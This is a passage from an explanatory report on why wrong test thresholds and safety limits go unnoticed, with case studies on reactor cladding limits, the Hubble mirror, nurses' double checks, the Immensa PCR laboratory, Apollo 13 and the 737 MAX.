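Reactor operators later kept fuel in use for much longer, and by the mid-1990s they were getting about twice as much energy from it as regulators had expected in 1973. *Technical Basis for Revision of Embrittlement Criteria in 10 CFR 50.46* (Sheron, 2008) reported that one type of cladding became brittle at about 16% oxidation when new, but at only about 8% after long use. If engineers calculated that used cladding of this type would reach 12% oxidation in an accident, it would pass the test even though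 it would be brittle.

The change comes mainly from hydrogen. During normal use, cooling water slowly corrodes the cladding and releases hydrogen, some of which enters the metal. In an accident, this hydrogen speeds up the damage done by oxygen. After long use, the fuel pellets also bond to the cladding, so oxygen can enter it from the inside as well. Tests on new, empty tubes could not show either effect.

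Sheron, head of research at the NRC, found no significant flaw in the early experiments. Different batches of new cladding became brittle at between 16% and 20%, so 17% was a reasonable limit for new metal, though slightly too high for some batches. Repeating the 1973 analysis would probably have confirmed it. Someone had to ask whether fuel in the 1990s still resembled the samples used to set the limit to find the problem.

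US researchers discovered in 1977 that oxygen could enter from the inside, and German tests confirmed it in 1979. In 1998 the NRC told operators to subtract the corrosion that had built up in normal use from the 17%, a correction it based on judgement, without direct data. The later experiments showed that hydrogen content was a better guide than the amount of corrosion. In 2005 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety told the commissioners that these requirements had "needed updating for 20 years".

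A safety margin can disappear after reviewers have relied on it, as the NRC's handling of a related danger shows. In a severe accident, cladding can swell, and broken fuel can then slide down into the swollen part and heat it further. Researchers noticed this in 1980. The NRC gave the issue low priority because other rules made accident calculations cautious enough to compensate. It later allowed operators to use more realistic calculations, which no longer guaranteed that caution. Staff reexamined the issue and dropped it, but Sheron warned that they may have overlooked how quickly the cladding would become brittle at the temperature they assumed.

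None of this proves that a particular reactor would have failed in an accident. Older fuel is less reactive, which may offset some of the loss of strength, but Sheron's researchers did not examine how much. They also found no practical limit that would keep the swollen part of a tube from becoming brittle, although in their tests that part stayed in one piece as long as its oxidation was limited.

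Thirty-five years after the original rule, Sheron recommended replacing the single figure with a limit that falls as the cladding's hydrogen content rises. The NRC's *Notice of Availability and Solicitation of Public Comments on Documents Under Consideration* (2008) then invited comments on the evidence, and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN replied that finding an appropriate criterion would take more research.

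The advisory committee proposed a different kind of rule, which would require only that the core remain coolable and leave the limits for each material to separate guidance that would be easier to update. NRC staff agreed with the aim but pointed out that guidance is not legally enforceable. A number in a regulation is easy to enforce, but the regulator has to change the law to correct it.

### A mirror polished to match a faulty template

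Perkin-Elmer polished the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-metre main mirror in cycles, each time comparing its surface with an optical template. A reflective null corrector, an instrument made of two small mirrors and a lens, produced the template. When polishing ended in April 1981, the mirror matched the template to within 0.014 wavelengths of light, better than the contract required.

Perkin-Elmer tested the shape of the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror against a faulty template, a device called a null corrector. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes how investigators measured the device nine years later and found its lens about 1.3 millimetres out of place, when the permitted error was a hundredth of a millimetre. Perkin-Elmer had therefore polished the mirror very accurately into the wrong shape. The mirror's actual error was about 0.4 wavelengths,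 nearly 30 times what the test showed.

The investigators' best explanation is a measuring error during assembly. Technicians positioned the lens by reflecting light off the end of a metal rod. A cap with a small hole covered the rod's end, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away near the hole. The technicians probably picked up a reflection from the cap instead of the rod. The adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough to reach the position this indicated, so they added spacers. The need for spacers should have prompted questions, but no record of a review survives.

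Two other instruments showed the fault at the time. The inverse null corrector imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror, so it should have shown no distortion, but it showed a clear one in 1981 and again whenever staff used it to align the equipment. A refractive null corrector, an older type of template made only of lenses, showed a similar error in the finished mirror. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the instruments for both errors.

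They trusted the reflective null corrector more because only it seemed capable of the accuracy the mirror needed, about 0.01 wavelengths. The inverse null corrector also had a small design error. But an instrument too coarse to certify a mirror can still reveal a gross mistake. The inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 wavelengths, about a third of the error it showed, and the refractive null corrector was accurate to 0.02, a twentieth of the error.

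Many people were in a position to review this work, but few saw the conflicting results. NASA had approved the plan to rely on a single instrument. The company's own technical advisers recognised that the plan was fragile, yet did not ask for the data. The division that made the mirror kept its measurement area locked, and quality staff had no access to it. Those staff were not optics experts, and most of the test procedures did not state what a correct result should look like. Some of the division's technical staff were deeply worried, but there is no sign that they formally raised their concerns outside it.

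NASA had paid for a second mirror, which Eastman Kodak made using different test methods. The investigators had every reason to believe that its shape was correct. Either this mirror or Kodak's test equipment could have been used to check the first mirror, but neither was. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as its optical assembly. A cheaper test could have revealed an error this large, and an advisory group recommended simple tests of that kind late in the project. Managers did not act on the advice. Costs were rising at the time, and the programme faced possible cancellation.

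The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit on 24 April 1990, and its first images exposed the error within two months. The telescope should have concentrated 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. Perkin-Elmer had left the faulty null corrector untouched, so investigators could calculate the mirror's true shape from it. *Hubble Space Telescope optics* (Burrows, 1991) reported that this shape agreed with the images from orbit, so engineers could design corrective optics with confidence. NASA hoped to fit a replacement camera in the summer of 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

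### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was wrong | Who had accepted the criterion | How long it lasted | What exposed it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorpyrifos | Safe dose came from incomplete data | EPA | Over 15 years in use; error unnoticed for 48 | Reanalysis of the original data | Lower dose in 1998, for another reason |
| Reactor valves | Test left out accident pressure and flow | Mechanical engineers' society and NRC | Until 1989, over three years after the first warning | Full-scale tests and operating experience | Tests at accident pressure or flow where practical |
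| Pulse oximeters | Overall error hid errors for people with dark skin | FDA | Not yet replaced in April 2026 | Reports about devices in use | Draft recommendations only |
| Fuel cladding | Limit for new fuel applied to old fuel | US nuclear regulators, after a hearing | 35 years, up to the 2008 findings | Experiments on used fuel | Proposed limit that falls with hydrogen content |
| Hubble mirror | Template had a misplaced lens | Perkin-Elmer and NASA | 9 years | First images from orbit | Corrective optics for the telescope |

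The errors in these cases came to light when someone went back to the original data, tested under different conditions or examined different samples, or when the product performed badly in use. Repeating the same test did not expose any of them. The evidence was often available long before anyone acted on it. The data that Coulston's team left out existed in 1972, the first findings about oxygen inside the cladding date from 1977, and Hubble's conflicting measurements date from 1981.

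These cases do not show how often criteria are wrong. A search for such errors misses the ones that nobody has exposed and that are still producing false passes. It also leaves out the many correct criteria, so there is no total to compare the failures with. Because each case illustrates a different kind of error, the cases also cannot show which kind is most common.

The durations are also an unreliable guide to how long wrong criteria usually last. If errors like the one in the hypothetical laboratory above take an average of 20 years to find, those found within the first 20 years will have lasted only 8.4 years on average. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that such errors come to light more than twice as fast as they do. Publicity may have the opposite effect and make the durations look longer, because an error that lasted for decades or spoiled a famous telescope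 is more likely to be written about than one that an engineer corrected after a month. All five cases also involve US government agencies, which publish many of their investigations, while a private company that finds a wrong limit in its own test plan may never tell anyone.

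## How often does a second person catch the error?

Organisations often have a second person check for wrong numbers. The best evidence on how well this works comes from hospitals, where nurses double-check many medicines before giving them and researchers can count the errors that get through. On ordinary wards, the second nurse almost always knows the first nurse's answer, and there is little sign that compulsory checks of this kind help. Independent checks did better in a recent experiment, but the nurses still missed more than a fifth of the errors.

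### Double checks on hospital wards

In 2016, researchers spent 22 weeks on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital required a second nurse to check most medicines independently and told nurses not to share details of the medicine before or during the check. Trained observers recorded every dose and the kind of check it received. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared these records with the patients' charts to find errors.

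Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 93.5% received a complete one, but only 36 (1.0%) were checked independently. The checks on the remaining 3,296 (92.5%) were primed, meaning that one nurse had given the other some of the details.

The double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and those with an incomplete check or none had 71. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from wrong timing. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, they estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so there was no clear benefit, though a moderate one remains possible. Only 231 doses went without a full double check, and nurses may have skipped it when a dose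 seemed easy. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which the researchers estimated adds up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital and costs 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Double checks looked more useful where they were optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and after adjustment the odds of an error were 29% lower. Only seven of these checks were independent, so a primed check can be useful. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure about the dose. A colleague who knows the nurse is unsure has more reason to look carefully than one doing a routine compulsory check. However, nurses also chose to double-check more often when they were not multitasking, and the adjustment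 may not have fully removed the effect of calmer conditions.

Other research on wards is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none examined harm to patients.

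Some studies do report large benefits. In Finland, a study of 32 nurses found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check, but it did not define what counted as a double check. An older randomised trial found that double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines. The Sydney observers found more than 200 times as many errors per dose than that trial did, so the two studies almost certainly counted different things as errors.

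Nurses also do not always carry out the double checks their hospitals require. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, in which nurses carried out between about 50% and almost 100% of required checks. Common obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems increased the number of checks, but evaluations of these measures were limited and inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a record of a completed check does not show that anyone made it independently. Similarly, two signatures on a test plan do not show that the second person checked it independently.

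### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a simulation know exactly how many there are to find. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) did this with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. They randomly assigned each pair to single or double checks and planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight.

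Double checks caught the wrong vial 100% of the time, and single checks 54%. The wrong dose was much harder to spot, and only seven of the 21 double-checking pairs and two of the 22 single-checking pairs noticed it. NursingCenter (2019), a literature review, notes that the difference for weight-based doses was not statistically significant. With so few pairs, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway, which may have narrowed the gap.

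Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose. A nurse can find a wrong vial by reading the label, but to find a wrong dose she has to check the number against the patient's weight. A wrong pass threshold is more like a wrong dose, because it looks plausible until someone works out what it should be.

In March 2026, researchers published the first good evidence on whether independent double checks work better than single checks. It came from a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave some sets of medicines after a single check and others after two separate checks, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 chances to find a planted error.

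Single checks found 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks found 77.7%. After adjustment, double checks found 11% more errors and took about five extra minutes per set of medicines. The whole benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% to 82.5% with double checks. Among less experienced nurses, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, which could be due to chance.

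The researchers attribute part of this to *social loafing*, people's tendency to make less effort when working in pairs. When they compared each nurse's performance in both roles, the less experienced nurses found 26% more errors checking alone than as the first of two checkers. Adding a second reviewer can therefore make the first less effective, and an organisation won't detect this by counting signatures.

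The instructions given to checkers can matter more than the number of checkers. In a simulation of outpatient chemotherapy, nurses used one of two checklists to look for four types of error, and they found between 0% and 90% of the errors, depending on the type and the checklist. Specific instructions worked better than general reminders, and adding a line telling nurses to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. By analogy, a reviewer told to "find the calculation behind the 10% limit" should do better than one told to "review the acceptance criteria", although this experiment did not test documents of that kind.

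### Why two readers miss the same error

People who already know an answer tend to see what they expect. *Double-Checking* (2003), by ISMP Canada, an organisation that studies medication errors, describes a pharmacist who correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 millilitres but typed 0.68 into the computer. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068, but he misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068 and missed the tenfold error. It would have been safer for him to type in his own figure and let the computer compare the two.

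Zhao and colleagues write that double-checking can shift responsibility between the two checkers, so that each pays less attention. They also write that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Similarly, if a senior engineer has signed a test plan, a junior reviewer may assume the pass threshold is right while the engineer relies on the reviewer to catch any error.

Two people who work separately can still make the same mistake if they use the same faulty material. ISMP Canada credits John Senders, a professor at the University of Toronto, with a distinction between *endogenous* and *exogenous* errors. An endogenous error arises in one person's mind, as when someone forgets to carry a digit. Another person is unlikely to make the same slip, so a second check is most useful for these errors. An exogenous error comes from the task itself, such as a screen that shows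 decimal points badly, and anyone who does the task is likely to make it.

A wrong threshold in a shared document is an external error for everyone who reads it later, even if it began as one person's slip. If the chatbot team's plan says 10% instead of 1.0%, every tester and reviewer who works from the plan will use the wrong number. A colleague who goes back to the risk analysis will find the correct limit, unless the mistake is in the risk analysis itself. Anyone who looked up the safe dose of chlorpyrifos in Coulston's report would have found the same wrong figure, because missing data had already distorted it. Catching that error required repeating the calculation from the original measurements.

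This restricts how much extra reviewers can help. Suppose 30% of an organisation's wrong limits come from the source document and 70% from copying it. Each reviewer checks the plan against the source and independently misses 10% of the copying errors. One reviewer misses 37% of all the wrong limits, two together miss 30.7%, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 30%.

### Calculating the effect of dependence

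Arguments for double-checking often rest on multiplying two error rates. People find about 95% of the mistakes in others' work, according to an article reprinted by ISMP Canada. If pharmacists make an error in 5% of prescriptions and a checker misses 5% of those, only 0.25% of prescriptions reach the patient with an error. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* includes a similar calculation, in which a check reduces the error rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. Both recommend double checks only for selected cases, and ECRI adds that automated checks such as barcode scanning may work better.

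The multiplication is valid only if the person who made the error and the person who checks it fail independently. Engineers who estimate risks at nuclear plants usually assume they do not. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, describe dependence between human actions as "the rule rather than the exception". Their method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), has five levels of dependence. Let *N* be the probability that the second reader would miss an error if the first reader had no effect on her. The formulas in the table give the probability that she misses an error the first reader has missed. Multiplying this by the first reader's miss rate gives the share of errors that both miss.

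| Dependence | Chance that the second reader also misses the error | Both miss it, if each alone misses 10% | Both miss it, if each alone misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 1.45% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 10% | 1% |

The formulas can be read as describing a second reader who sometimes checks properly and otherwise repeats the first reader's mistake. She repeats it one time in 20 with low dependence, one time in seven with moderate dependence, and half the time with high dependence. With high dependence, even a reader who would never miss an error alone (*N* = 0) will miss half of the errors the first reader missed.

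Dependence matters more when the readers are good. Low dependence raises the joint miss rate by about half when each reader misses 10% of errors, but sixfold when each misses 1%. With high dependence, ISMP Canada's 0.25% becomes 2.6%, ten times as many errors.

Adding a third reader does not make up for high dependence. THERP bases each person's chance of failure on whether the person immediately before failed. If each reader alone would miss 10% of errors, three highly dependent readers therefore jointly miss 10% × 55% × 55%, or about 3%, while two independent readers miss 1%.

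These formulas are a model, and analysts have to judge which level applies. The final edition of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is meant for estimating how human errors affect a plant's safety equipment, not for reviewing test plans. In 2021, the NRC published a newer method in which analysts work out how one person's failure changes the situation the next person acts in.

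The trial with 82 nurses allows a rough comparison of the model with measurements. The third column below shows what the single-check results would predict if two nurses missed errors independently and each caught errors as well in a pair as alone.

| Nurses | Errors found by a single check | Errors found by two checks, if misses were independent | Errors found by two checks, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
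| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

For all nurses together, the measured figure is almost exactly the 77.5% that THERP gives for high dependence. For the experienced nurses, it is close to the THERP figure for moderate dependence, 83.1%. The less experienced nurses did worse than the THERP figure for complete dependence, which is possible because THERP does not allow for a first checker who becomes less careful when a second one is coming. The nurses had been told to check separately, so separate checking evidently does not make two people's misses independent.

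The same result could arise without either nurse influencing the other. Suppose half of the errors are so obvious that everyone finds them, and each nurse independently misses about 67% of the other half. Each nurse then misses about 34% of all errors, and both miss about 23%, which also matches the trial. In that case, both nurses miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The cause doesn't change how many errors get through, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. Separating the readers reduces their influence on each other but does not make a hard error easier to see.

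### Referees and spreadsheet inspectors

Referees for scientific journals do work more like threshold review, because they read a finished document and look for faults in its reasoning without an answer key. Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). The 221 who returned a review found two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports helped. The trial did not test the separate measure of hiding a document's answer from reviewers.

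For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 BMJ referees. On average the referees found 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the referees between papers had only a small effect.

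If each referee finds a quarter of the errors and they miss errors independently, two will find 44% between them, and it will take about eight to find 90%. In practice it would probably take more, because referees tend to notice the same faults. In all three of Schroter's papers, the fault they reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

These results may understate how often a reviewer would catch a single wrong threshold. A referee has to judge a whole paper and can stop looking once she has found enough to reject it, while a threshold reviewer can put all her effort into one number. But the referees were experts in the kind of research they were reading. The planted faults were also visible in the text, whereas a test plan may contain nothing that shows its threshold is wrong.

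Spreadsheets are a closer match, because their errors are in numbers and formulas. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko had 60 students search a spreadsheet for planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. If the three members of each group had missed errors independently, the groups would have found 95%. THERP's formula for high dependence again comes close, giving 83%, but two matches on a five-level scale are weak evidence for the formula.

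Panko's groups caught more than half of the errors that a single student would have missed, so a second and third reader can be worth having. But an inspector can often see from the spreadsheet itself that a formula adds up the wrong cells, while a reader usually can't tell from a test plan alone that a limit was mistyped.

### From planted errors to wrong thresholds

Most of the hospital studies tested whether nurses followed an instruction (verification), not whether the instruction was right (validation). In Sydney, the researchers looked for departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions and hospital policy, so a nurse who followed one of those documents when it was wrong would usually have counted as correct. This suggests that the hospital results overstate how often a second reader would catch a wrong threshold. The second nurse has a chart that shows the right answer,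 while the second reader of a test plan may have to find the right document first, or work out the limit from data that only one department holds.

Planted errors are also much more common than real ones. The 82 nurses had more than one error to find for every two doses, and they knew they were in an experiment. An engineer may review test plans for years without seeing a wrong limit, and is probably less alert as a result, even where the law requires independent verification.

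Threshold reviewers have one advantage over nurses, which is time. A nurse has only minutes while a patient waits, but a limit may stay in force for years, so an organisation can justify spending several days working it out again. In Sydney, routine double checks at 6.4 minutes each took up a lot of staff time because the hospital gives about 1,800 doses a day.

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures this directly by planting wrong acceptance criteria in realistic test plans and seeing who finds them. Such a study would not have to be large. Suppose reviewers who see the limit catch 50% of the wrong ones, and reviewers who have to derive it themselves catch 70%. With about 93 reviewers in each group and one wrong limit per reviewer, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some plans would need a mistake in the source document as well as in the plan,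 because planting only copying errors would make independent checks look more effective than they are.

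## What does document routing do, and where does it fail?

A second reader can catch a wrong limit only if they know what the limit should be or where to look it up. In a large organisation, few people do. The engineer who calculated how much water a reactor needs after an accident may work for a different company from the technician who writes the pump test. Document routing should connect them by sending each acceptance criterion to someone who could tell if it was wrong, and sending later changes back to the same person.

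In the chatbot example, the analyst who derived the 1% limit would immediately notice a 10% limit in the test plan. But the plan may go only to the head of testing, a lawyer and the manager who wants to release the model. None of them has read the risk analysis, so all three can sign in good faith. The analyst may also approve a correct plan in March and not be told that a colleague retyped it in June.

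### Routing rules for nuclear plants

US nuclear regulators have had explicit routing rules since 1970. *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the quality requirements for nuclear plants under 18 criteria. Four of them cover how a plant sets, writes down and uses a pass threshold.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| III, Design Control | Someone other than the original designer checks the design, including the acceptance criteria for tests. The organisation that made the design approves changes to it. |
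| V, Instructions, Procedures, and Drawings | Written instructions include acceptance criteria, as numbers or as descriptions. |
| VI, Document Control | Authorised staff review documents and changes before release and send them to the place where people do the work. The organisations that reviewed the original also review the changes. |
| XI, Test Control | Test procedures use the limits in the design documents, and someone evaluates the results. |

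Criterion III, which matters most here, lists the design work that needs a check. *Design Control*, a handbook for new NRC inspectors by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, quotes it in full. The list includes reactor physics, stress calculations and "the delineation of acceptance criteria for inspections and tests". A test limit is therefore part of the design, and a second person must check it, just as they would a stress calculation. The checker can review the work, repeat the calculation by another method or run a test. She may work for the same organisation as the designer. The rule does not forbid her to see his answer first, so a check made after seeing it still complies.

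The four criteria should connect a pump's test limit to the analysis behind it. An analyst calculates that the plant needs 200 gallons a minute in an accident, and a colleague checks the figure (III). The test procedure states the limit in writing (V), and that limit comes from the analysis (XI). If someone later wants to lower the limit to 160, the request goes back to the organisation that approved 200 (VI).

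Criterion III also requires companies that share a design to agree on procedures for reviewing, approving, distributing and revising the documents that pass between them.

These rules were in force when Kewaunee's pump test had the wrong limit, and Kewaunee was not unusual. According to Lara and colleagues, NRC inspections in the early to mid-1990s found broad weaknesses at some plants, where equipment or operating procedures no longer matched the safety documents. Engineering is difficult to inspect, according to the handbook, because a safety margin can shrink without anyone readily noticing.

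Document routing can fail when an organisation stays on the distribution list after losing the knowledge that put it there. Nuclear plant operators had kept such poor records of design requirements that the NRC asked them to reconstruct them. An engineer reviewing a proposed change to a 20-year-old limit may have the authority to approve it but no record of why his predecessors chose that limit. Criteria III and VI also let the operator name a different organisation to approve changes. Operators need that option because the original designer may have gone out of business, but the replacement may inherit the drawings without the reasons behind them.

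### The Immensa laboratory

In autumn 2021, people in England who tested positive for COVID-19 on a quick lateral flow test at home or at school usually took a PCR test to confirm it. A PCR test detects the virus's genetic material, and the laboratory sets a threshold on its equipment for how much counts as positive. Only people with a positive PCR result had to isolate, so a negative result worked as a pass.

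Staff at a laboratory in Wolverhampton, run by the private company Immensa Health Clinic, set this threshold wrongly. Between 2 September and 12 October 2021, the laboratory processed 417,000 tests for the government and reported about 9,000 positives. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) first estimated that the laboratory had reported 43,000 positive samples as negative. It later revised this to about 39,000, or roughly four out of five positive samples.

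UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, published in November 2022, examines how the government chose, approved and monitored Immensa's laboratory. Most of the investigators came from UKHSA, but none had worked on the testing programme. They did not investigate Immensa's actions, so the report mainly covers who could have caught the error, not how the technicians made it.

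#### How the laboratory won approval

NHS Test and Trace was the government body that ran mass testing until UKHSA absorbed it on 1 October 2021. Its validation team of scientists assessed each new laboratory on a form with 34 criteria, using documents the laboratory supplied and sometimes an online tour.

Immensa's Wolverhampton laboratory first applied in December 2020. On 20 December the head of the validation team approved it by email, on the understanding that Immensa would send its verification report and other missing documents the following week. Staff updated the form at least six times by mid-March, but the team never completed it under that contract. The laboratory tested samples from January until May.

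Immensa won a second contract in July 2021, and the validation team went back to the same unfinished form. On 26 August the team marked all 34 criteria "approved", although the form did not define what a laboratory had to show for approval. One criterion required accreditation to either of two international standards for laboratories. Immensa had neither, and the form instead recorded a certificate for a medical device standard. The team approved the criterion anyway, and witnesses suggested that its members had accepted a promise to apply for accreditation.

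Another row concerned the accuracy of the laboratory's test. Immensa submitted a report, dated the day of the approval, in which its results agreed perfectly with those from another test and another laboratory. UKHSA could not establish how this fitted with the later failure. The comparison may not have been able to reveal a wrong threshold, for instance if the positive samples contained so much virus that they would have tested positive at almost any threshold. Or staff may have entered the wrong threshold afterwards. The validation team reviewed changes that laboratories asked to make, but it could not review changes it wasn't told about.

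On 31 August, Test and Trace held a meeting to decide whether Immensa could start testing. All 131 items on the readiness checklist were marked complete. Only seven concerned quality, and those relied on the validation team's form, so the checklist added no new check of the laboratory's accuracy. Attendees noted that Immensa had not supplied a full verification report. They accepted a summary and asked for the full report within 14 days. Testing began two days after the meeting. The validation team later told investigators that it had not known about the request, and nobody has found a record that the report arrived.

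Outside experts from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) were also assessing the laboratory, for work Immensa did for private customers. Immensa ran two brands of test, and the PerkinElmer one, which it used for the government's samples, had the wrong threshold. By August, Immensa had told UKAS that it no longer used the PerkinElmer test for private customers, and UKAS's conditional recommendation in September covered only the other brand.

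#### How the warnings went astray

Six days after testing began, health staff in Bristol logged the first sign of trouble. Many more followed.

| Date in 2021 | Information | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | At a Bristol school, 60 of 62 people with positive lateral flow tests had negative PCR results | Regional staff logged it as a local outbreak |
| 13 September | Swindon council reported similar conflicts | An official forwarded the email to the testing incidents address; any response is unclear |
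| 22 September | A testing site in Weston-super-Mare noticed fewer positives since its samples began going to Immensa | No record that anyone investigated |
| 23 September | Regional staff named PCR errors as one of three possible causes | The national incident team kept its attention on lateral flow tests |
| 30 September | Two people with negative results from Immensa had tested positive at another laboratory | Any action is unclear |
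| 7 October | Epidemiologists showed that the conflicting results clustered in certain regions, mainly the South West | Senior staff ordered a comparison of laboratories |

The most useful evidence was already in a daily email that the team managing the laboratories sent to a wide list of colleagues. It gave each laboratory's share of tests with no valid result, the time taken, and the share of positives. Immensa's share of positives was below 1% on most days. The laboratory processed about 10,000 samples a day, so it was usually reporting fewer than 100 positives when UKHSA's first estimate implies about 1,250. On a few days the share jumped, once to 18.9%, and then fell back.

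The team's written comments covered only the first two figures. They knew that the share of positives depended on where the samples came from, because people with symptoms test positive more often than care home staff on routine checks, so they watched for long-term trends and ignored daily swings. Ignoring small differences was sensible, but the mix of samples does not explain this one, because UKHSA accounted for the mix when estimating how many positives to expect.

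A separate incident team handled the complaints and logged about 8,000 problems a month. It did not use the daily figures, and the team that produced them did not join the discussion until about 7 October. Clinical advisers told the incident team that lateral flow tests were the most likely cause. On 24 September, officials advised people to act on the PCR result when the two tests gave different results. An internal review later attributed much of the delay to the assumption that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". Hubble's makers had dismissed their conflicting measurements for a similar reason.

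The map of conflicting results led senior staff to ask on 8 October for the share of positives at each laboratory. On 12 October the laboratory team identified Immensa's share as exceptionally low, and UKHSA suspended testing there the same day.

If officials had done this on 22 September, when the email from Weston-super-Mare arrived, the laboratory would have issued about 19,000 fewer false negatives, assuming they were spread evenly over the 41 days. The actual reduction would probably have been somewhat smaller, because the laboratory reported more positives than usual in late September.

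UKHSA could not say that correcting any single weakness in contracting or monitoring would have prevented Immensa's error. A complete form, for example, might not have stopped a technician from entering the wrong setting. The investigators were more confident about detecting the error, and found that information available at the time would have led them to the laboratory sooner.

### Apollo 13 and the Boeing 737 MAX

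At Immensa, reviewers may never have seen the wrong threshold. In the two cases below, engineers approved a design for certain conditions, and someone later changed those conditions without bringing the change to everyone whose approval depended on them.

#### The thermostat in the oxygen tank

The Apollo spacecraft carried oxygen in tanks with electric heaters, and each heater had thermostatic switches to cut the power if the tank became too warm. North American Aviation built the spacecraft and bought the tanks from Beech Aircraft. North American's 1962 specification called for 28 volts, the spacecraft's own supply. In 1965 the company revised the specification to 65 volts because ground crews at the launch site wanted to pressurize the tanks faster. At 65 volts, a heater gives off about 5.4 times as much heat as at 28.

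Beech received the revised specification but did not change the switch specification, and the switches could open safely only at the lower voltage. NASA's review board later found that all three organisations had missed the mismatch in their document reviews. The tests did not reveal it either, because neither the qualification nor the acceptance tests required the switches to open under load. The cold of a full tank of liquid oxygen also normally kept the switches closed on the ground.

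In March 1970, ground crews could not empty one of Apollo 13's tanks in the usual way, so they ran its heaters on 65 volts for about eight hours. When the tank warmed up and the heater switches began to open, the current probably welded them shut. The heaters kept running and damaged the insulation on wires inside the tank. About two weeks later, on the way to the Moon, the tank failed and crippled the spacecraft, but the three astronauts returned safely.

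The change had reached the right company, but nobody there or at the two organisations that checked its work asked which other parts depended on the old figure.

#### The 737 MAX's flight control system

Boeing's 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing assessed the danger of a malfunction based on that design.

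After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement for a high g-force before it could act, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the previous limit. A single faulty sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow could now trigger MCAS repeatedly. Boeing judged that the change did not make the hazard worse, and did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a revised formal safety assessment.

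The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. The training staff agreed to leave MCAS out of their report on the aircraft, and US airlines' manuals omitted it too. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down, killing 346 people.

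The failure may have been more than a routing mistake. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022. Whatever the pilots intended, the specialists depended on Boeing to tell them about a change that some of their FAA colleagues had already seen. A rule that sent notice of every increase in the system's authority to everyone who had relied on the earlier figure would have made it harder to leave the specialists uninformed, by accident or on purpose.

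### How documents reach people and errors still get through

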